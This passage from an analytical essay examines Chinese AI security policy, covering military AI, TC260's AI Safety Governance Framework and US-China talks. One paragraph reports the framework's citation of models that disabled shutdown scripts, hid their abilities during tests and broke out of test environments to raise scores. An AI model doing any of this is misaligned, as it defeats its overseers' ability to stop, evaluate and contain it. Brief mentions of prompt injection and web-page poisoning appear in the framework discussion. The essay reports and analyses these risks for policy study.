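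The rules resemble the 2018 white paper in treating public opinion as a matter of security, but this does not show that the paper caused them. CAC had already used nearly the same test in its October 2017 rules on new technology for online news, almost a year before the white paper. The labelling duty also had precursors. 魏 and colleagues cited an earlier draft regulation that would have required labels on synthetic news and posts, as well as rules on online audio and video that called for conspicuous labels, security assessments and the refuting of rumours. CAICT and CAC also worked under the same leadership and doctrine of political security, which could have led both to similar conclusions. CAICT's ministry was involved in making the rules, so some influence is possible, but proof would have to come from the drafters or their papers.

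### Military AI as a goal and a danger

Chinese military policy treated AI mainly as a capability that China needed more of. The government's defence white paper of July 2019, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, said that war was becoming informationised and that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". It also acknowledged that the People's Liberation Army had not finished mechanising and lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. The military risk it described was technological surprise by a stronger rival. CAICT had also treated other countries' new weapons as a threat, but only the defence white paper stated that China should therefore modernise faster.

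In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), Jacob Stokes, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, described China's military AI goals to a commission of the US Congress. He explained that the Chinese Communist Party decided in 2020 to pursue mechanisation, informationisation and intelligentisation together by 2027 instead of one after another. In October 2022 Xi Jinping called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". Stokes also cited a Georgetown study of 343 Chinese military equipment contracts, which found AI purchases in seven areas, including drones, logistics, target recognition and information warfare. He had little public evidence of what the military had put into service, and he judged that none of its lethal weapons yet had meaningful autonomy based on AI.

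In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons in Geneva. It urged all countries, especially major ones, to avoid seeking absolute military advantage and to prevent miscalculation and escalation. It also said that weapons should remain under human control and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. The position paper went further than CAICT's single sentence against an arms race because it described how a weapon should work.

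However, the paper did not bind the Chinese military or provide a way to check compliance. "Human control" can mean that a person approves each shot, or only that someone could switch the weapon off. More than two years later, Stokes still considered China's policy on lethal autonomous weapons ambiguous and thought it left room to build them if the technology matured. Compliance would be hard to verify even for governments that wanted to. Even the Chinese military scholar who, Allen had reported for CNAS, supported arms control said that AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor.

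China's civilian and military institutions are only partly separate, since Xi leads both the Party commission that oversees internet policy and the one that commands the armed forces. Stokes expected China's leaders to hesitate before giving AI a role in strategic decisions, partly because the technology was immature and partly because they insist on tight political control, especially over nuclear weapons.

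### The dispute over strategic stability

Chinese scholars disagreed about whether military AI makes war between great powers more likely. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (2020), Jia Zifang of China Foreign Affairs University and Wang Dong of Peking University argued that on balance it makes war less likely. They called AI an "enabler" that improves existing forces without creating a new kind of war. They noted that an AI pilot had beaten an experienced American pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights in 2020. A fighter pilot needs about five years of training, whereas trained software can be copied into any number of drones. Swarms of cheap drones could then keep fighting after some were lost.

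Jia and Wang argue that drone swarms give China and the United States more reason to avoid a war. Both countries depend on a few vital assets, such as aircraft carriers, airfields, command centres and large radars. Drones make these easier to destroy but lack the range and power to replace them. Each country can therefore do more damage to the other while remaining as exposed as before.

Jia and Wang expected AI to have very little effect on nuclear deterrence. A drone with ordinary explosives cannot break open a hardened missile silo. Drones would also struggle to find every mobile launcher hidden in mountain tunnels or every missile submarine in the ocean, and they could not intercept a falling warhead. AI can make better use of sensor data, but it cannot find a target that the sensors miss. Enough missiles would survive a surprise attack for the country to strike back, so no great power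 would gain by attacking first.

Some of the Chinese scholars they cited were less confident. Luo Xi had warned in 2019 that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war. Autonomous weapons might increase the advantage of striking first, better surveillance might expose the forces meant for retaliation, and AI advice might leave leaders less time to decide. Que Tianshu and Zhang Jiteng thought that AI could improve missile defences, which would also weaken retaliation.

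Jia and Wang have the stronger case on nuclear weapons, at least for countries with large territories and many missiles. Their argument about conventional war is weaker, because the victim of a first strike might be unable to hit back. They wrote that a force which observes, decides and acts much faster than its enemy can make the enemy's whole system collapse. In a crisis, that gives a country a reason to strike before it loses its own airfields. Their only answer was that future swarms might fight on after the rest of a military had failed, which they presented as a distant possibility.

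They also acknowledged that a country falling behind in conventional forces might try to compensate with nuclear threats, and that a conventional operation might look like the start of a nuclear one. On the second danger, they quoted Zhao Tong and Li Bin, who imagined American underwater drones hunting Chinese attack submarines. In this scenario, China could not be sure that its nuclear-armed submarines were safe and might respond forcefully, which the United States might then take for aggression.

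Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023) reviewed the wider debate, including much foreign work, in *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They found a case for stability different from Jia and Wang's, which was that better intelligence can make both threats and reassurances more believable, and that AI could help inspectors verify agreements. But an enemy could corrupt the data used to train an AI adviser, or leaders could trust its advice too much. Other researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, because cautious armed forces adopt new software slowly. In the American military, getting permission to share the necessary data could take six months. Zhu and colleagues did not expect agreement soon, because most participants argued from theory and had little evidence from actual use.

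They nevertheless proposed that China and the United States discuss a shared commitment to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. It would be hard to make such a promise believable. Zhu and colleagues gave little weight to American assurances on the subject because the US Air Force was adding AI to the B-2, a bomber that can carry nuclear weapons. An American official could raise much the same objection to China's 2021 position paper, since the Chinese military was buying AI for its own weapons and revealed little about how it used them.

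## National AI safety frameworks and military talks, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a general classification of AI risks that it has revised every year since. The framework now serves much of the purpose that CAICT's six categories were meant to serve in 2018. It covers political threats under several headings, and its guidance is for people who build, run and use AI products, not for armies. China has addressed military AI elsewhere, including in talks with the United States.

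### Three versions of the framework

TC260 released version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. It was meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposal for international cooperation on AI, according to the introduction in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), an English edition from SESEC, a European standards office in China. The framework separated risks inherent in the technology from risks in its application. It divided the second group into network, real-world, cognitive and ethical domains, according to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners' summary, *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The cognitive domain included "cognitive warfare", or attempts to change how an opponent's people or leaders think. This was the nearest equivalent to CAICT's concern with public opinion. The real-world domain included the danger that AI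 could help people without expert training make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, in 2025, made derivative risks a separate category. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng described these in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) as wider effects on society, such as job losses and ethical problems. TC260 also rewrote its safety guidelines to cover an AI system's whole life cycle, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer saw growing concern in this version about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI.

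TC260 published version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. According to the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 wrote the text with research institutes and companies under the guidance of CAC, the internet regulator. Version 3.0 keeps the three earlier classes of risk. Inherent risks are flaws in models, algorithms, data or computing facilities. Application risks come from careless or malicious misuse. Derivative risks are effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control. For example, a chatbot that invents a quotation is an inherent risk, while a person who has it forge a letter is an application risk.

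The framework is not binding, but Wen expects regulators to use it as a benchmark. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described this as CAC's way of keeping its influence. After the rules on generative AI, CAC was in no hurry to issue more binding law and worked through TC260's yearly updates instead.

### National security in version 3.0

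TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) mentions national security in its first principle, which calls for prompt action against risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security or human survival. None of its three classes of risk is named after national security. CAICT treated national security as one kind of risk, while TC260 treats it as something any kind of risk might damage. A flaw in a model and a hostile campaign can therefore both threaten it.

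This removes some of the overlap in CAICT's list but makes political and military threats harder to find, because they no longer share a heading.

| Concern | Place in the 2018 white paper | Place in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of public opinion | National security | Application risk, as malicious use |
| Military operations | National security | No chapter, set of guidelines or appendix of its own |
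| Cyberattacks that use AI | Cybersecurity | Application risk |
| Dependence on foreign technology | Management, as a weakness of Chinese industry | Inherent risk, in the supply chain |
| AI that escapes human control | No category of its own | All three classes |

The framework also treats political content as a technical fault. TC260 warns that false or biased training data can distort a model's values and even lead it to produce illegal information. It lists this as an inherent risk, along with hidden instructions that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, illegal content includes incitement to subvert state power. A chatbot that gave a forbidden answer about the Party could therefore count as a defective product, even if nobody was trying to manipulate anyone.

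The weapons TC260 discusses in its chapter on risks include software. It warns that an attacker can now order a complex cyberattack in ordinary language, or build a cyberweapon that works by itself and spread it to others. It groups drone swarms with automated warehouses and connected cars, and warns that one faulty or hijacked machine could set off a chain of accidents. TC260 is a standards committee that writes guidelines for developers, operators and users, so it can do little about the rival armies that worried CAICT.

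The largest addition is loss of control. CAICT assumed in its definition that somebody applies the AI, whereas TC260 describes cases in which nobody intended the harm. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 classes these as inherent risks. It classes an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) deciding on a cyberattack while doing a legitimate job as an application risk, and a general escape from human control as a derivative risk. In its preface, TC260 adds that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people might not be able to foresee how fast or in what direction it will develop.

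TC260 also applies CAICT's argument that cyberspace risks spread to the physical world. Agents make this argument more convincing because an error by software that can operate a machine or make a payment can cause damage without a person acting on it.

TC260's list of inherent risks includes "certain countries" using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. This entry fits the category badly, because an export ban is a foreign government's decision and would be just as harmful if the technology had no flaws. It makes more sense as a complaint about American policy.

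### The Russian and Iranian campaigns of 2026

The two schemes lead to different responses when applied to the same events. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, The Record, October 2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know who they were working for. Some of the Russian operators' claims spread so far that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have attracted little attention.

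The forged documents and articles belong to information security in CAICT's scheme. The campaigns also fit national security for the countries they targeted, since foreign operators were using AI to influence public opinion. They are better examples than Cambridge Analytica in that the false identities and hidden foreign direction were reported, so an official would not have to guess whether an angry post was a genuine grievance. They are no better as evidence that such campaigns change opinion, because an official denial shows only that a claim reached people.

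The remedies CAICT listed were opinion monitoring and automated content review. A regulator following them would watch social media for the spread of the forged documents and remove what it judged harmful. This might catch the Russian material once it was popular, but it would be less effective against a plausible article published in a real newspaper under an invented journalist's name.

Under version 3.0, the campaigns are application risks because people deliberately misused a working product. They may also show an inherent risk if ChatGPT's safeguards should have stopped the forgeries and did not. TC260 grades risks by the setting of use, the system's capability and the scale of use. A political setting would raise the grade of these campaigns, while the fairly small number of articles and the simple task of drafting text would lower it.

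Regulators would then focus on the company rather than the public. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a Chinese state media report, the government is to improve rules and standards and strengthen monitoring, while companies build security into every step from design to withdrawal. Li Yangchun, whose research institute helped write the framework, described three layers of testing: a company's own assessment, a check by an outside body, and spot checks by regulators. For these campaigns, officials could ask whether the developer had tested if its model would forge documents, and whether it could trace the output to an account. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre under CAC, acknowledged that such safeguards still lacked regular professional testing.

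OpenAI's bans were the kind of action this approach expects of a company. But they could not close the research centre or withdraw the articles, and they depended on the operators using a service that OpenAI controls. TC260 points out that users can remove or weaken the safeguards of an open-source model, and that its developer cannot update every copy. Operators who switched to such a model would not need an account that a company could ban.

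### The Ministry of State Security on ideology

Security officials still treat AI's political dangers as a separate subject. In September 2026, a CAC magazine published an article by Chen Yixin, head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Chen wrote that hostile forces were using generative AI and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict cheaply and on a large scale. He called this a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

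Chen's wording is more specific than CAICT's definition, which did not say who might threaten the political system. He identified hostile forces and malicious actors as the threat, described their method, and included ideology among the things to protect. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig 2026), a partial translation with a summary, describes what is at stake for the ministry, including the Communist Party's leadership and governing position. Chen himself invoked the holistic national security concept of 2014.

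However, Chen named no campaign, country or case in China Daily's account. Automated political rumours are possible, and OpenAI's report the following month described something similar elsewhere. But the article does not show how many such rumours reached people in China. It also does not show how the ministry distinguishes a hostile rumour from an unwelcome report, so the breadth that Kania and others criticised in 2018 remains.

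Much of the article concerned matters closer to the ministry's daily work. Chen warned that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect and sort sensitive data, and that some Chinese users carelessly put such data into foreign AI products. More than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026, so even rare mistakes could expose a lot of data. His proposals included stricter security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and faster work on specific AI laws, which would go beyond TC260's voluntary framework.

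The Chinese government wants to use more AI in its administration. Cowhig notes that the 2025 "AI Plus" plan promotes AI in public safety, law enforcement and cyberspace governance.

### Generative AI and cognitive warfare

Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, who had argued in 2020 that AI makes war between great powers less likely, were more pessimistic about its use on public opinion. In *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* (2025), they argued that generative AI makes cognitive warfare more effective because cheap tools can quickly produce large amounts of humanlike text and images. They argued that it also changes the nature of cognitive warfare, since the material can now change faster than human writers could change it and causes lasting pollution of the information people rely on. They concluded that the new cognitive warfare would inevitably deepen divisions between countries and raise the risk of conflict.

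The two articles are compatible. The earlier one examined only whether a government could gain by attacking first. Even if a government knows it cannot win, its public may have become more hostile to the other country, which could make it harder for the government to back down in a crisis.

"Inevitably" is too strong. Few people noticed the Iranian comments, which suggests that more text does not mean more influence. Jia and Wang's point about pollution is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on persuading anyone immediately. The articles by Iran's invented journalists could remain online for years, and an AI system that searches the web might repeat their claims to someone who never saw the originals. TC260 lists a related danger in version 3.0, tampering with web pages to poison the information that a model uses.

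Qi Haotian of Peking University offers a way to compare this slow harm with the danger from weapons. In *超越二元论* (2025), he sorts relations between countries over AI by how high a risk is and how easily people can identify it. Military deployment is a high risk because it can cause large and immediate losses. Technical problems are usually easy to identify, while complex interactions and long-term, indirect effects are not. Polluted information seems to be one of the risks that are hard to identify. Qi adds that governments that disagree about how high a risk is will also differ in how willing they are to cooperate. This is likely to be a particular problem with political speech, because an American official may regard what Chen calls a threat to ideological security as ordinary journalism.

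### Military AI and talks with the United States

Public evidence of the Chinese military's use of AI has grown since Stokes found little in early 2024, but most of it still concerns research and purchases. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, a Reuters report from November 2024, said that researchers with links to the Chinese military had adapted an American open-source model to answer questions on military subjects. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them once the model was public. In October 2025 Reuters described a vehicle from Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, that used the Chinese model DeepSeek and could carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Because this was a manufacturer's demonstration of a product it wants to sell, it does not establish how many vehicles the army has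 or whether they would work under fire.

American intelligence agencies judged in their *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025 that the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate personas. Eighteen months later, Chen accused hostile forces of doing very similar things to China. Both are claims by intelligence services about a rival, and neither service published evidence that would let outsiders check them.

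Chinese criticism of American military AI has a similar weakness and basis. Zhu and colleagues named a specific weapon, the B-2 bomber. Chen wrote more generally that algorithms increasingly determine how accurate a strike is and may influence who wins a battle. He also called AI a strategic battleground among major powers. Each government worries about the other's progress and sees it as a reason to speed up its own.

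American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Zhu and colleagues had proposed a similar commitment a year earlier.

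The Lima statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves out software that might inform that decision, such as a program that interprets radar signals or recommends a response. A president with only a few minutes to act on a false warning would still count as being in control. The two leaders also set up no inspections. But the promise is easier to believe than a ban on autonomous weapons would be, because neither country gave up anything it was known to want. It also gives later negotiators an agreed principle to extend.

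In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The subject is wider than nuclear command and overlaps with the concern about self-improving AI in TC260's preface. Agreement could be harder to reach here, because both countries hope the same systems will give them an economic and military lead.

Some Chinese scholars doubt that nuclear diplomacy is a good model for such talks. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, argue that the comparison hides differences in how the two technologies work and affect the world. They also think it encourages people to see AI as a new Cold War between two powers and to overlook everyone else. The first objection is strong on verification, because inspectors can count missile silos, while a model is a file that anyone with access can copy. The second applies more to a general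 agreement on advanced AI than to the Lima statement, which was about nuclear weapons themselves. TC260 prefers a broader forum and names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for common rules.

China and the United States may find it easier to discuss misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, since neither government gains from it. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy discussed the subject with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in Munich in February 2026, and published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026) the following month. One chapter discusses whether the two countries can contain the danger together. Both governments would have to share some of what they know about how dangerous their countries' models are, but neither army would have to reveal its weapons.
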